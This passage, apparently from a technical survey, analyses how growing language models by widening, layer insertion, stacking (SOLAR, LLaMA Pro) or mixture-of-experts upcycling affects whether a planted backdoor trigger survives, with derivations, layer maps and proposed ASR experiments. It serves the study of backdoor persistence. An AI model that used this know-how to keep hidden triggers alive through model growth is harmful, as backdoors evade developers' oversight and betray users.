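bert2BERT (2022) applied width growth to transformers. As Glocker and colleagues describe it, the method fills a widened layer with weights from that layer and from the one above. Mixing layers helps to make the new units different from the old ones, but a unit from the next layer up does not in general compute the same thing as any unit in the current layer. A trigger detector could therefore appear one block earlier than in the parent, where its inputs are different.

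LEMON (2024) expands a network without changing its output. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that split outgoing weights unevenly between copies. If two copies receive a quarter and three quarters of the original weight, for example, the incoming weights of the second learn three times as fast as those of the first under plain gradient descent. LEMON also lowers the learning rate sooner than usual, on the reasoning that an expanded model starts closer to a good solution. The earlier decrease should reduce the total change to the inherited weights, so a comparison of operators should use the same schedule for all of them.

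Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, simplified the procedure with HyperCloning, which copies every hidden coordinate the same number of times. For a doubling, it replaces each hidden weight matrix W with

[ W/2  W/2 ]
[ W/2  W/2 ].

If the input is two copies of x, each half of the output is Wx/2 + Wx/2 = Wx. Copying every unit the same number of times also leaves the root mean square unchanged, so RMSNorm scales each copy as it scaled the original. In three families of language models, the grown models reached the final accuracy of randomly initialized models 2.2 to 4 times as fast. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) uses a similar rule, duplicating neurons and dividing their output weights by the growth factor.

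Samragh and colleagues also report that models grown by HyperCloning tend to forget at the beginning of training, most visibly in their OLMo model. HyperCloning preserves the original model's function, so this forgetting comes from the training that follows. They do not establish the cause, but note that sufficient training makes up for the forgetting. However, an implanted trigger lost in the same period might not come back.

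Yu and colleagues studied widening halfway through training, in a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion parameters. They filled the new width with copies, random weights or zeros, and tested each with and without rescaling to keep the RMS of the activations constant. The rescaled versions started with a higher loss but finished with a lower one. Among the rescaled versions, copying did significantly worse than the alternatives. It became the best option only after Yu and colleagues cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients for the new weights and temporarily raised their learning rate. A developer who wants the lowest final loss may therefore choose an operator or training schedule that preserves less of the parent model's behaviour than another would.

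Keeping the RMS constant also does not always preserve the function. If an operator copies every unit once, Yu and colleagues' rule divides the outgoing weights by 2, which preserves the function exactly. If it copies only half of the units, the rule multiplies all outgoing weights by 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63. An uncopied unit then contributes 63% of what it did before, and a copied pair contributes 126%. A trigger that depends on one unit could therefore become stronger if the operator copied that unit and weaker if it did not. Yu and colleagues' main experiments doubled the width, so they would not have shown this effect.

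### How fast copied units learn

Suppose a hidden unit with incoming weights u, outgoing weight v and activation h = φ(u · x) is replaced by r identical copies, each with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v/r. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the next layer's input, and let η be the learning rate.

Under plain gradient descent, the outgoing weight of each copy changes by −ηδh, as in the parent, so the total outgoing weight of the r copies changes r times as much. The gradient for each copy's incoming weights is δ(v/r)φ′(u · x)x, which is 1/r of the parent's. Every copy receives the same update, so their shared activation changes 1/r as fast.

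Under an Adam-like rule, every weight moves by roughly a fixed amount, so the total outgoing weight again changes r times as fast. But each copy's incoming weights now move as far as they did in the parent.

In the earlier example with input (2, 1), the second hidden unit had an activation of 5, an incoming weight of 2 from the first input, and an outgoing weight of 4. With δ = 1, the first step gives:

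| | Parent | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Total outgoing weight, gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 4 → 3.95 | 4 → 3.90 |
| Incoming weight, gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 2 → 1.92 | 2 → 1.96 |
| Total outgoing weight, fixed step of 0.01 | 4 → 3.99 | 4 → 3.98 |
| Incoming weight, fixed step of 0.01 | 2 → 1.99 | 2 → 1.99 |

Ma and colleagues worked out the learning rates that keep a widened network matching its parent during training. Inverting their rules gives the speeds above and extends them to networks in which every hidden width grows by a factor r. The next table shows how fast each group of weights changes the function, relative to the parent, if the developer doesn't change the learning rate.

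| Weights | Gradient descent | Adam-like step |
|---|---|---|
| Into copied units, one layer widened | 1/r | 1 |
| Out of copied units, one layer widened | r | r |
| Token embeddings, all widths multiplied by r | 1/r | 1 |
| Matrices between two widened layers | 1 | r |
| Final output matrix, all widths multiplied by r | r | r |

With Adam, doubling every width therefore makes updates to most matrices change the function about twice as fast. These speeds apply at the start of training, before the widened and unwidened networks have moved far apart.

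Without noise or other randomness, exact copies with matching optimizer states also stay identical during training. Yu and colleagues call this a "symmetry lock" and show that it persists under AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole matrices. Extra copies of a trigger unit therefore provide no backup, because any update that damages one copy also damages the others.

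Samragh and colleagues found that copied weights became less alike in most layers, with their cosine similarity falling from an initial value of 1. They suggest that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This fits the symmetry argument, because dropout can switch off one copy and leave the other active.

### Predictions for a planted trigger

The predictions here are derivations, not measured results.

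Widening that exactly preserves the network's function should also preserve the trigger before any further training. This applies to Net2WiderNet, HyperCloning and padding with zero outgoing weights, provided the implementation handles normalization, attention and the output layer correctly. Random padding and shrink-zero-perturb do not guarantee this.

Copying the units that carry a trigger should leave the response unchanged, because each of r copies contributes 1/r of the original amount. However, if every unit has r copies, the effective number of contributing units, N, becomes r times as large, because the sum of absolute contributions stays the same while the sum of their squares falls by a factor of r. A trigger carried by one unit in the parent would therefore appear to be spread over two in a doubled model. Anyone comparing N before and after growth should first add up the contributions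 of identical copies.

Net2WiderNet's random mapping makes a concentrated trigger harder to study. When a layer doubles from n to 2n units, the chance that a given old unit gets no extra copy is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for a large layer. The unit gets one extra copy in another 37% of cases and two or more in the remaining 26%. The ASR at step zero is the same for every draw, but the unit's learning speed varies. An experiment should either fix the mapping or repeat it with several random draws. For a trigger spread over thousands of units, these differences should mostly average out.

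The optimizer and the weights that carry the trigger then determine whether it fades faster or slower than in dense continuation, the control in which the parent trains further without being enlarged. If clean training weakens the trigger by changing the outgoing weights of copied units, widening should make it fade faster at an unchanged learning rate. If clean training weakens it by changing the incoming weights, widening should slow the fading under plain gradient descent and make little initial difference under Adam.

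Neither effect matters for a ReLU unit active only on triggered prompts. On clean text its activation and gradients are zero, and multiplying them by r leaves them at zero. Such a unit can still lose its effect through weight decay or changes elsewhere in the network. Smooth activation functions, which are common in language models, give weaker protection because the unit's gradient is rarely exactly zero. Adam can turn small gradients into sizeable steps.

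Ma and colleagues' theorem gives the most precise prediction. If the developer adds no noise, copies and rescales the optimizer state, adjusts the learning rates and other settings as they prescribe, and trains on the same data in the same order, the widened model computes the same function as dense continuation at every step. Its ASR must therefore follow the same curve, apart from rounding error. An experimenter could run this condition first to test the code. But Ma and colleagues' tuning always selected some noise, so a widened model trained for performance would not normally follow this curve.

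The closest measured evidence suggests that widening reduces forgetting. Glocker and colleagues used HyperCloning to widen an English model from 180 million to 572 million parameters, then trained it on twelve other languages. For multilingual training, they report that this direct widening was the best setup for using data efficiently and limiting forgetting of English. But they added noise to the copies and included some English text in the training data, so the model was still being trained on the skill they measured. A trigger would get no such training, and the extra capacity that helped protect English might not protect the trigger.

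## Adding depth by inserting or repeating layers

A developer can deepen a trained parent network by inserting new layers that at first do nothing, or by repeating some of its existing layers. Inserting layers this way can preserve the parent's function exactly, but repeating layers generally changes it, because a repeated layer receives inputs that it never received in the parent.

### Layers that start as the identity

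Net2DeeperNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced alongside Net2WiderNet, turns one layer into two. If the parent computes h = φ(Wx), the grown network computes

h = φ(U φ(Wx)),

where U starts as the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Training can then alter U like any other weight matrix. The two networks agree at step zero only if applying φ twice gives the same result as applying it once:

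φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every v.

ReLU meets this condition. It maps −2 to 0 and 3 to 3, and applying it again changes neither result. The sigmoid does not meet it, since it maps 0 to 0.5 and then 0.5 to about 0.62. No sigmoid layer can act as the identity over the required range, so the operator does not work for sigmoid networks.

An inserted batch normalization layer would normalize its input again, so Chen and colleagues set the layer's scale and bias to undo this, using statistics from a forward pass over training data. When the network runs with stored statistics, the correction is the same for every input, so it works as well on triggered images as on clean ones.

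They tested the operator on an Inception classifier, whose modules contain pairs of convolutional layers. To each pair, they added two more pairs that started as the identity. The deeper network reached good accuracy much faster than the same network trained from random weights. It needed no added noise, because noise serves to make copied layers diverge and an identity layer is not a copy of another layer.

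The residual stream makes insertion easier in a transformer. A block adds a correction F(h) to the stream h, so it does nothing whenever F(h) = 0, whatever the activation function. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) uses this to expand LLaMA2-7B from 32 blocks to 40. The method divides the 32 blocks into eight groups of four and places a copy of each group's last block on top of the group. In each copy, it sets the attention layer's output projection and the feed-forward layer's last matrix to zero. All other weights keep their trained values.

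The copied hidden units therefore still compute activations but add nothing to the residual stream. For example, if a unit in block 4 detects a trigger, the new block above it contains a copy of that unit that has no effect on the output.

### Which weights train first

Let a be the activations of the new block's hidden units, V its zeroed output matrix, and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the stream just after the block. The block adds Va, so

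∂L/∂V = δaᵀ and ∂L/∂a = Vᵀδ.

When V is zero, ∂L/∂V is generally nonzero but ∂L/∂a is zero. The weights that produce a receive their gradients only through ∂L/∂a, so the first training step changes V but not those weights. V is then nonzero, so they can train from the second step on.

A block with one weight on each side of the hidden unit shows the order. Suppose it adds v·u·x to the stream, with x = 1, u = 2 and v = 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and δ stays at 1 for both steps.

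| | v (zeroed output weight) | u (weight behind it) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 |
| After step 1 | −0.2 | 2 |
| After step 2 | −0.4 | 2.02 |

Under plain gradient descent, u moves slowly at first because v is small, but Adam would move u by nearly a normal amount from the second step.

Some methods that make an added block contribute nothing at first also prevent it from training. As *LLaMA Pro* explains, an earlier method by Shen and colleagues (2022) set the scales of the block's normalization layers to zero. LLaMA's gated feed-forward layer then receives a zero input, so both factors of every hidden unit are zero, and so is the derivative of their product. The normalization scale therefore gets no gradient and stays at zero.

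The same gradients suggest that an inserted copy of a trigger detector would stay disconnected during training on clean text. The outgoing weights of hidden unit j change in proportion to its activation aⱼ. As in a widened layer, clean text therefore gives no gradient to a ReLU unit that is active only on triggered prompts. This protection is again weaker with smooth activation functions.

### Training new blocks around a frozen parent

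The *LLaMA Pro* experiment froze the original blocks and trained only the eight new ones, on about 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. A trigger stored in the original blocks would therefore keep all its weights, although the new blocks could mask it by cancelling its signal or changing what later blocks receive. An experimenter could check this without retraining by removing the new blocks, which restores the parent and its original ASR as long as the token embeddings and output layer also stayed fixed.

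The new blocks changed the model's behaviour little on ordinary text outside their training domain. *LLaMA Pro* reports that, on general questions, 92.6% of the tokens the expanded model chose were also LLaMA2-7B's first choice, and only 0.7% ranked below its third. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.39 to 3.46 on one general test set and fell from 9.46 to 5.25 on Python code. These tests contained no planted triggers, so they give no useful bound on how much an ASR could have changed.

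Another experiment in the paper shows that a grown model can lose the parent's behaviour even when the parent's weights are frozen. This time the experimenters trained the new blocks on legal text and varied where they inserted them.

| Position of the eight new blocks | Average on five language benchmarks | Score on a legal task |
|---|---|---|
| Spread through the model | 56.70 | 75.11 |
| All at the top | 56.19 | 60.98 |
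| All at the bottom | 29.36 | 0.81 |

Identity blocks have no effect before training, wherever they are inserted, and all 32 original blocks kept their weights. The collapse in the last row must therefore have come from training the new blocks. *LLaMA Pro* suggests that changes at the bottom of the model disrupted its foundation and the errors spread upwards.

Inserting new blocks below a trigger detector is therefore probably riskier than inserting them above it. In the Gaperon models, the trigger representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the depth, or roughly blocks 3 to 8 in a 32-block parent. The *LLaMA Pro* layout puts its first new block after block 4, so training that block could change the input to the later blocks in that range.

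The protection also ends when the original blocks are unfrozen. To produce the instruction-following version, the developers trained all the blocks on about a million examples, at a tenth of the earlier peak learning rate. From that point, training could overwrite a trigger in the original blocks.

### Progressive stacking and G_stack

Progressive stacking, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019 for the text encoder BERT, trains a shallow model, places a copy of the whole stack on top, and resumes training. It can repeat these steps several times. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tested a one-step version called G_stack. With a growth factor of 4, G_stack turns a six-layer model into a 24-layer model by stacking four copies of layers 1 to 6. In a 1.1-billion-parameter test, growing the model in one step gave an average benchmark accuracy 2.4 points higher than doubling the depth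 twice with training in between.

In its main comparison, the paper took models of 400 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, enlarged them to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. The new parameters came from one of four sources, each with a depth and a width version. The speed-ups below are relative to training the larger model from scratch, and they take the small model's initial training into account.

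| Source of the new parameters | Added depth | Added width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| A learned mapping from trained weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

G_stack deepens a model by stacking copies of its layers. At 7 billion parameters, it needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that conventional training reached after 300 billion, a speed-up of 54.6%. In a very long run at 410 million parameters, the speed-up fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion. Stacking gave a clear benefit when the model had first been trained on a billion tokens, but no real benefit when it was untrained. The gain therefore comes from what the parent model learned, even though stacking does not preserve the parent's function.

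Zeros were almost as fast as copies, so speed alone gives a developer little reason to choose repetition over insertion.

Samragh and colleagues later reported large speed-ups from HyperCloning, so the poor results for width do not hold for every widening method and training setup. Researchers have also moved away from repeating the whole stack. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that duplicate layers in the middle. MIDAS duplicates a middle block of four layers, and LIDAS duplicates the layers at the exact midpoint. At 1.7 billion parameters, both roughly matched the held-out loss of a conventional model with about 80% of its training compute. This is a speed-up of about 25%, half of what G_stack achieved, though the two studies used different growth schedules and training setups.

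### Why repetition changes the function

Number the parent's blocks from 1 to L, and write Fₗ(h) for everything that block l adds to the stream. The parent computes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), for l = 1, …, L.

If a developer stacks a second copy of all L blocks on top, the second copy of block 1 receives h_L instead of h₀. It therefore adds F₁(h_L), where the original added F₁(h₀), and every later copy also receives a different input from its original. The network would compute the same function only if these L extra updates left the output unchanged, which the stacking rule does not ensure.

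Normalization can make the second copy of a detector behave very differently from the first. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the first of which marks the trigger. A detector unit computes ReLU(z − 0.5), where z is the normalized value of that coordinate. Early in the network the stream is (3, 4), with a root mean square of 3.54, so z is 0.85 and the unit outputs 0.35. By the top of the network, other blocks have raised the second coordinate to 20. The trigger coordinate is still 3, but z has fallen to 0.21, so the copied unit outputs 0. If those blocks had instead increased the trigger coordinate, the copy might have responded more strongly than the original.

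Even copied blocks that repeat the parent's contributions exactly could raise or lower the ASR. Suppose the token that starts the planted response leads the best ordinary token by 1 logit, because trigger-related blocks add 3 to the lead and the other blocks subtract 2. If those two tokens are the only candidates, the planted token's probability is 73%.

| Contributions that repetition doubles | Lead | Probability of the planted token |
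|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Trigger-related only | 6 − 2 = 4 | 98% |
| Other blocks only | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |
| Both | 6 − 4 = 2 | 88% |

Real copies would not repeat their contributions so neatly, because their inputs differ.

### SOLAR's layer map

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, introduced depth up-scaling, which repeats only part of the parent. They made two copies of a 32-layer model that used the weights of Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then joined what was left. The grown model has 48 layers, made up of the parent's layers 1 to 24 followed by its layers 9 to 32.

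| Parent layers | Positions in the grown model | Input at step zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 | Same as in the parent |
| 9–24, first copy | 9–24 | Same as in the parent |
| 9–24, second copy | 25–40 | Changed |
| 25–32 | 41–48 | Changed |

Kim and colleagues chose which layers to repeat so that the mismatch where the two copies join would be smaller. Repeating all 32 layers would feed the output of layer 32 into layer 1, and training might not repair such a large mismatch quickly. In SOLAR, the output of layer 24 goes into layer 9 instead. They report that performance fell below the parent's at first and recovered rapidly with further pretraining. They attribute the rapid recovery to the smaller mismatch, but their ablation studies don't test this explanation because they cover only instruction and alignment tuning.

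If the Gaperon range carries over to this parent, the trigger representation forms in layers 3 to 8, all of which appear only once in the grown model. The Gaperon results can also be read as showing that detection occupies the first four to seven layers whatever the depth, and those layers also appear only once. The first 24 layers of the grown model have the same weights and inputs as in the parent, so at step zero the trigger signal leaving layer 24 must be identical to the parent's.

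Any damage must come afterwards. The signal has to pass through 16 extra layers before it reaches parent layers 25 to 32, which receive inputs they were not trained on. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, most of the trigger heads were in the upper third, which here would start around layer 22. A few of those heads would appear twice, and the rest would appear once with changed inputs. The feed-forward layer that turns the signal into French words was in the last block, so its counterpart would also appear once, at the end.

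Full twofold stacking would instead repeat the detector's layers, 3 to 8, at positions 35 to 40, where they would receive activations that the parent had already processed for its output layer. A detector that works by finding particular token embeddings might no longer detect them there. It might also respond to an ordinary prompt whose late-layer activations resemble the trigger. An experimenter should therefore count planted responses on clean prompts as well as on triggered ones.

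Whether part of a detector is repeated depends on the exact layer boundaries. *XMainframe* (2024) applied the same recipe to DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which has 30 layers, but removed six layers from each copy. The grown model runs through layers 1 to 24 and then 7 to 30, so layers 7 to 24 appear twice. The Gaperon range would end halfway through layer 8 of this parent, so the last part of a detector could be repeated.

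Both maps keep all the parent's layers in their original order, with extra layers in between. At step zero, skipping positions 25 to 40 of the SOLAR model therefore recovers the parent exactly. If ASR falls at step zero but returns when the experimenter skips those layers, the trigger was still in the model. Once training resumes, the remaining layers change too, so the test is no longer exact.

### Three ways from eight layers to twenty

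*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) gives a rare side-by-side comparison of layer orders. The technical report describes the training of LightningLM, a family of language models grown in stages from a small dense model. At one stage, a 5-billion-parameter mixture of experts was deepened from eight layers to twenty. Shravan tried three layer orders in short training runs and recorded the next-token loss in nats.

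| Order of parent layers | Last layer | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 100 | Last logged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8, 1–4, 1–8 | 8 | 4.544 | 3.629 | 3.738 |
| 1–8, 1–8, 1–4 | 4 | 4.519 | 3.634 | 3.657 |
| A "mid-block" variant | Not compared here | 4.893 | 3.646 | 3.702 |

Guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would give a loss of 11.8, so all three orders kept much of what the parent had learned.

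Shravan chose the order that ends on layer 8, although its last logged loss was 0.081 nats higher than that of the order ending on layer 4. He argues that the output layer had learned to use layer 8's output and had never been trained on layer 4's. He thinks further training would close a small gap in loss but would not fix that mismatch without a deliberate recalibration phase.

The measurements give this argument little support. If the output layer could not use layer 4's output, the layer order ending in layer 4 should have started with a high loss, but it had the lowest loss at step 1. One likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running sum, which has already passed through layer 8 twice when it reaches the final layer 4. The runs were also too short to show whether training would repair a mismatch.

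These figures also do not show that the rejected order was better. All three losses were higher at the last logged step than at step 100, which suggests that variation between training batches was at least as large as the differences between orders. In grading the evidence for his claims, Shravan classes these figures as reproducible from saved logs. That makes them more reliable than the comparisons he could report only from session records, but not more precise. The comparison of orders also used an earlier checkpoint than the one he enlarged.

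The choice of order could affect a trigger more than it affects these losses. A quarter of eight layers is two, so a detector in the Gaperon range would sit in layers 1 and 2. Both fully specified orders use those layers three times. If layer 8 turned the trigger signal into the planted response, one order would end with that step, while the other would run four more layers after it. Two grown models with almost the same loss on ordinary text could therefore have different ASRs at step zero. LightningLM replaces most of its standard attention with a recurrent mechanism, so the result might also differ in an ordinary transformer.

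### What repeated layers come to compute

Results at step zero show only how the copied layers behave in their new positions. Kapl and colleagues studied what the copies do after long training, comparing conventional models with depth-grown models and with looped models, which run the same layers several times with shared weights. Depth-grown models also start with repeated layers, but training can change each copy separately.

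The grown and looped models developed similar internal patterns. In the 1.7-billion-parameter LIDAS model, the size of the attention layers' contributions rose and fell every four layers, matching the block size used for growth. The looped models showed the same cycle. In each four-layer segment, one layer also drew on the outputs of many earlier layers. Kapl and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model perform iterative computation, in which successive groups of layers apply similar operations to refine the same stream.

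Repetition also made late layers more important. In the conventional model, predictions settled earlier and the last layers changed them less. In LIDAS, the late layers kept changing which tokens ranked highest, and accuracy on a variable-tracking task rose until later in the stack.

The copies appear to be useful, at least for some tasks. On simple reasoning tests, LIDAS scored 48.02% and the conventional model scored 34.62%, although both had a held-out loss of 1.96. At 360 million parameters, the gap was only 1.5 points, and MIDAS did slightly worse than the conventional model. Kapl and colleagues also ran a middle block of a depth-grown model several times at inference. This as much as doubled accuracy on some of the reasoning tests, although the model had never been trained that way.

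These findings make it less likely that training switches repeated layers off. If the middle copies learn to refine a signal further, they might also refine a trigger signal that passes through them. But late layers that do more work have more opportunity to change a planted response formed in earlier layers. Kapl and colleagues planted no trigger and grew their models gradually during pretraining, so their study cannot show which effect would be larger when layers are added to a finished model all at once.

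### What this implies for a trigger

Like those for width, these predictions are derivations, not measured results.

Inserting inert blocks, which initially leave the network's output unchanged, should preserve the trigger until further training begins, however many blocks the developer adds. Net2DeeperNet with a suitable activation function and transformer blocks with zeroed output projections both work this way. If the developer then trains only the new blocks, training can mask the trigger but not overwrite it, because the original weights stay fixed. Masking should be most likely when the new blocks come before the layers that detect the trigger, because all the input to those layers then passes through weights that are changing.

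Repeating layers gives no such guarantee. At step zero the trigger may survive unchanged, become stronger or stop working. The initialization rule alone does not determine which, because the outcome also depends on which layers detect the trigger, which produce the response, and how the copies react to their new inputs. The ASR of a repeated-layer model therefore has to be measured before training resumes, because a later measurement would mix the effect of repetition with that of further training.

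SOLAR's map should disrupt an early detector less than full stacking does, because it does not repeat the detector's layers and it reproduces the parent's computation through layer 24. It does not protect the layers that produce the response, so a trigger whose response depends on the final layers could fail even though the signal reaching layer 24 is intact.

Fast recovery on ordinary text would not show that the planted response had recovered either. As with shrunken weights, training on clean text can repair that response only through components the response shares with ordinary language, so the loss could return to the parent's level while the attack success rate stays low.

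## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts uses only some of its new weights on each token. Whether a dense parent's trigger still works at step zero after upcycling therefore depends on what the operator copies and how the router weights the copies it selects.

### The 2022 recipe

*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method. It keeps the number and shape of the parent's blocks and copies the embeddings and the attention, normalization and output layers. In some blocks (half of them in the main experiments), a set of experts replaces the feed-forward layer, and each expert starts as a full copy of that layer. The router has no counterpart in the parent, so it starts with small random weights. Training then resumes with the parent's batch size, weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

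Komatsuzaki and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on T5, a family of encoder-decoder language models. Putting 32 experts in every second block increased T5 Base from 248 million parameters to 2 billion. After further training with about 60% of the parent's original compute, the upcycled model scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the dense model scored 77.1. A mixture of experts trained from scratch with the same extra compute scored 74.5, and needed about 120% of the parent's original compute to catch up with the upcycled model. In one image classifier, upcycling raised accuracy by one percentage point with 13% extra training time, while the dense model needed 58% extra for the same gain.

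The upcycled models started out worse than their parents, even though every expert was an exact copy. In the image classifiers, this initial drop was larger when there were more experts or when the new layers were near the bottom of the network. The drop was smallest when the new layers were at the top or in every second block.

Copying still worked much better than starting the experts from random weights. Komatsuzaki and colleagues trained an image classifier for 14 epochs (passes through the training data), converted it, and trained it for 7 more. With random experts, the model took a long time to catch up, regardless of the number of experts. A trigger would probably do worse than ordinary accuracy, because replacing feed-forward layers with random experts removes whatever part of the trigger those layers held, and training on clean data does not restore it.

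### Why exact copies can still change the output

Let pᵢ be the routing weight of selected expert i. If every expert is a copy of the parent's feed-forward layer F, the layer's output for a token with vector x is

Σ pᵢ F(x) = s F(x), where s = Σ pᵢ over the selected experts.

The experts all compute the same thing, so the choice of experts makes no difference and only s matters. If s is 1, the layer's output equals the parent's, even with a random router.

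Routers usually apply a softmax to their scores, which gives all the experts together a total weight of one. The selected experts get only part of that total unless the model renormalizes their weights. With eight experts and equal scores:

| How the router sets the weights | Weight of each selected expert | s |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all eight, keep the top two | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| Softmax over all eight, keep the top one | 1/8 | 0.125 |
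| Softmax over all eight, keep the top two, divide by their sum | 1/2 | 1 |
| Keep the top two, softmax over those two | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two procedures give the same weights for any scores. When the scores are equal, the first shrinks the layer's output to a quarter of the parent's. This is the worst case, because the two largest of eight weights that sum to one must total at least 0.25. A random router has slightly unequal scores, so s is usually somewhat higher than 0.25 and differs from token to token. Triggered tokens may therefore have a different s from ordinary ones.

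Routers can stay close to uniform even after training. Mirvakhabova, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (*Dirichlet-Prior Shaping*, 2025) upcycled small language models into vision-language models with four experts per layer. With conventional training methods, the trained router's weights still clustered around 0.25.

Skipping renormalization does not preserve the parent's function, but it gave better results for language models in two studies. In *Sparse Upcycling*, renormalizing helped the image classifiers but lowered the language model's SuperGLUE score from 79.3 to 78.8. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) consistently got better results on NVIDIA's Nemotron models by applying the softmax before selecting the top experts than by selecting first. They suggest that selecting first discards useful information in the absolute size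 of the router's scores.

Exact preservation also means that the language loss cannot train the router at first. If the experts are identical and s is always 1, changing the router's weights cannot change the output, so the gradient of the language loss with respect to those weights is zero. The language loss starts to train the router only once the experts differ. A load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts, can change the router's weights before then.

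### What the wrong scale does to a planted response

If s is below 1, the feed-forward contributions to the residual stream shrink but the attention contributions do not. The next normalization can't correct this, because it rescales the whole stream at once. The ASR may fall or rise, depending on which components support the planted response.

Suppose the token that starts the planted response competes with one ordinary token. For trigger A, the feed-forward layers add 5 logits to the planted token's lead and the rest of the model subtracts 2. For trigger B, attention adds 5 and the feed-forward layers subtract 2. If upcycling converts every feed-forward layer and the inputs to each layer stay fixed, the planted token's probability is:

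| s | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 99% |
| 1 (the parent) | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 73% |

In a real model, an error in one layer also changes the input to the next, so the outcome would be harder to predict.

As defined here, a trigger that fails for this reason is diluted. The test for this is exact at step zero, because dividing each converted layer's output by that token's s restores the parent's computation and therefore the original attack success rate.

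Ordinary loss may not reveal the mistake, especially after some training. Shravan warns that some growth errors leave a plausible checkpoint or loss even though the conversion has already broken something the model depends on.

### Tokens that reach no expert

Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly used expert choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. In ordinary routing, each token goes to the experts that score highest for that token. With n tokens, E experts and a capacity factor C, each expert takes Cn/E tokens. Every expert therefore processes the same number of tokens, but a token may go to several experts or to none.

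When no expert picks a token, s is 0 and the layer adds nothing to that token's vector. If 32 experts picked at random and independently, a token would miss all of them with probability (1 − C/32)³², or about 36% for C = 1 and 13% for C = 2. Real routers do not pick independently, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. Komatsuzaki and colleagues point out that with renormalized weights, the layer matches the parent exactly for every token that at least one expert picks, and raising C reduces the number of tokens left out.

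A token that no expert picks could matter a great deal to a trigger, because in the Gaperon models, information about the three trigger words usually gathers at the last of them. If no expert picks that token, the trigger loses the layer's contribution at that position. The experts' choices also depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so the same prompt could produce the planted response in one batch but not another. An experimenter should run each triggered prompt in several batches, then raise the capacity until every token is picked. If the ASR recovers at the higher capacity, the trigger was still in the model.

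This problem is less common in models that write text one token at a time, because experts cannot rank tokens the model has not written yet. Komatsuzaki and colleagues therefore used expert choice only in T5's encoder and let each token pick two experts in the decoder. But ordinary routing can also drop tokens. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an optional mode that limits how many tokens each expert accepts. Tokens above the limit skip the expert and continue along the residual stream. An experiment on triggers should leave that limit off at first, so that the effects of dropped tokens aren't mistaken for damage to the weights.

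### Splitting one layer into many small experts

Many newer models use a large number of small experts. A developer cannot copy a whole feed-forward layer into an expert an eighth of its size, but can divide the layer. Its output is a sum over hidden units, so cutting the units into G groups, or shards, gives

F(x) = F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_G(x).

A token gets the parent's output if the selected experts include every shard equally often and the weights on each shard add up to one.

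He and colleagues cut a layer into eight shards and copied each shard eight times, producing 64 experts. Each token used eight of them, so computation per token stayed about the same as in the parent. With an ordinary random router, the loss was very high and did not return to the parent's level. A router that picks eight of the 64 experts at random has about a 0.4% chance of selecting one copy of every shard, and so the whole original layer. It misses any particular shard 32% of the time.

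Virtual group initialization makes the router pick a complete set of shards. It numbers the copies of each shard from 1 to 8 and gives all copies with the same number the same router weights, so they get the same score. The copies with the highest-scoring number fill all eight places, one for each shard.

A smaller example shows what the routing weights then do. With two shards and two copies of each, the four experts might have these weights:

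| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Shard 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The top two experts are copy 1 of each shard, so every shard is included, but their output is 0.3F₁ + 0.3F₂ = 0.3F rather than F.

He and colleagues correct the scale by enlarging the experts' weights. If the router is nearly uniform, as they assume, then with E copies of each of G shards and T experts per token, the output is T/(EG²) times the parent's, so the correction is EG²/T. In the small example this is 2 × 4/2 = 4, which turns 0.3F into 1.2F rather than F because the selected experts' router weights were 0.3, not the assumed 0.25. For the model with 64 experts the correction is 64.

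They split this factor between the expert's input and output matrices. Their 15-billion-parameter model uses squared ReLU, which squares the positive activations, so multiplying both matrices by c multiplies the output by c³. A correction of 64 therefore requires c = 4.

That calculation does not carry over to gated layers. In the common SwiGLU layer, each hidden unit multiplies one projection of the input by a smooth function of another, called the gate. If the developer multiplies all three matrices by 4, a unit with a gate input of 1 contributes 86 times as much as before, but one with a gate input of −1 contributes only 4.3 times as much. After the router divides both by 64, the first unit supplies 134% of its original contribution and the second 7%. A trigger concentrated in a few units could therefore change considerably, while the change in one spread over thousands would depend on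 the average across those units.

Putting the whole correction into the output matrix would avoid this distortion, because the expert's output is proportional to that matrix. However, He and colleagues found that this worked worse in training. The divided correction worked well in their 2-billion-parameter SwiGLU model, but they measured its loss, not how closely it reproduced its parent. An experiment on inheritance should use the output-matrix version as its exact condition and treat the divided version as a separate, approximate operator.

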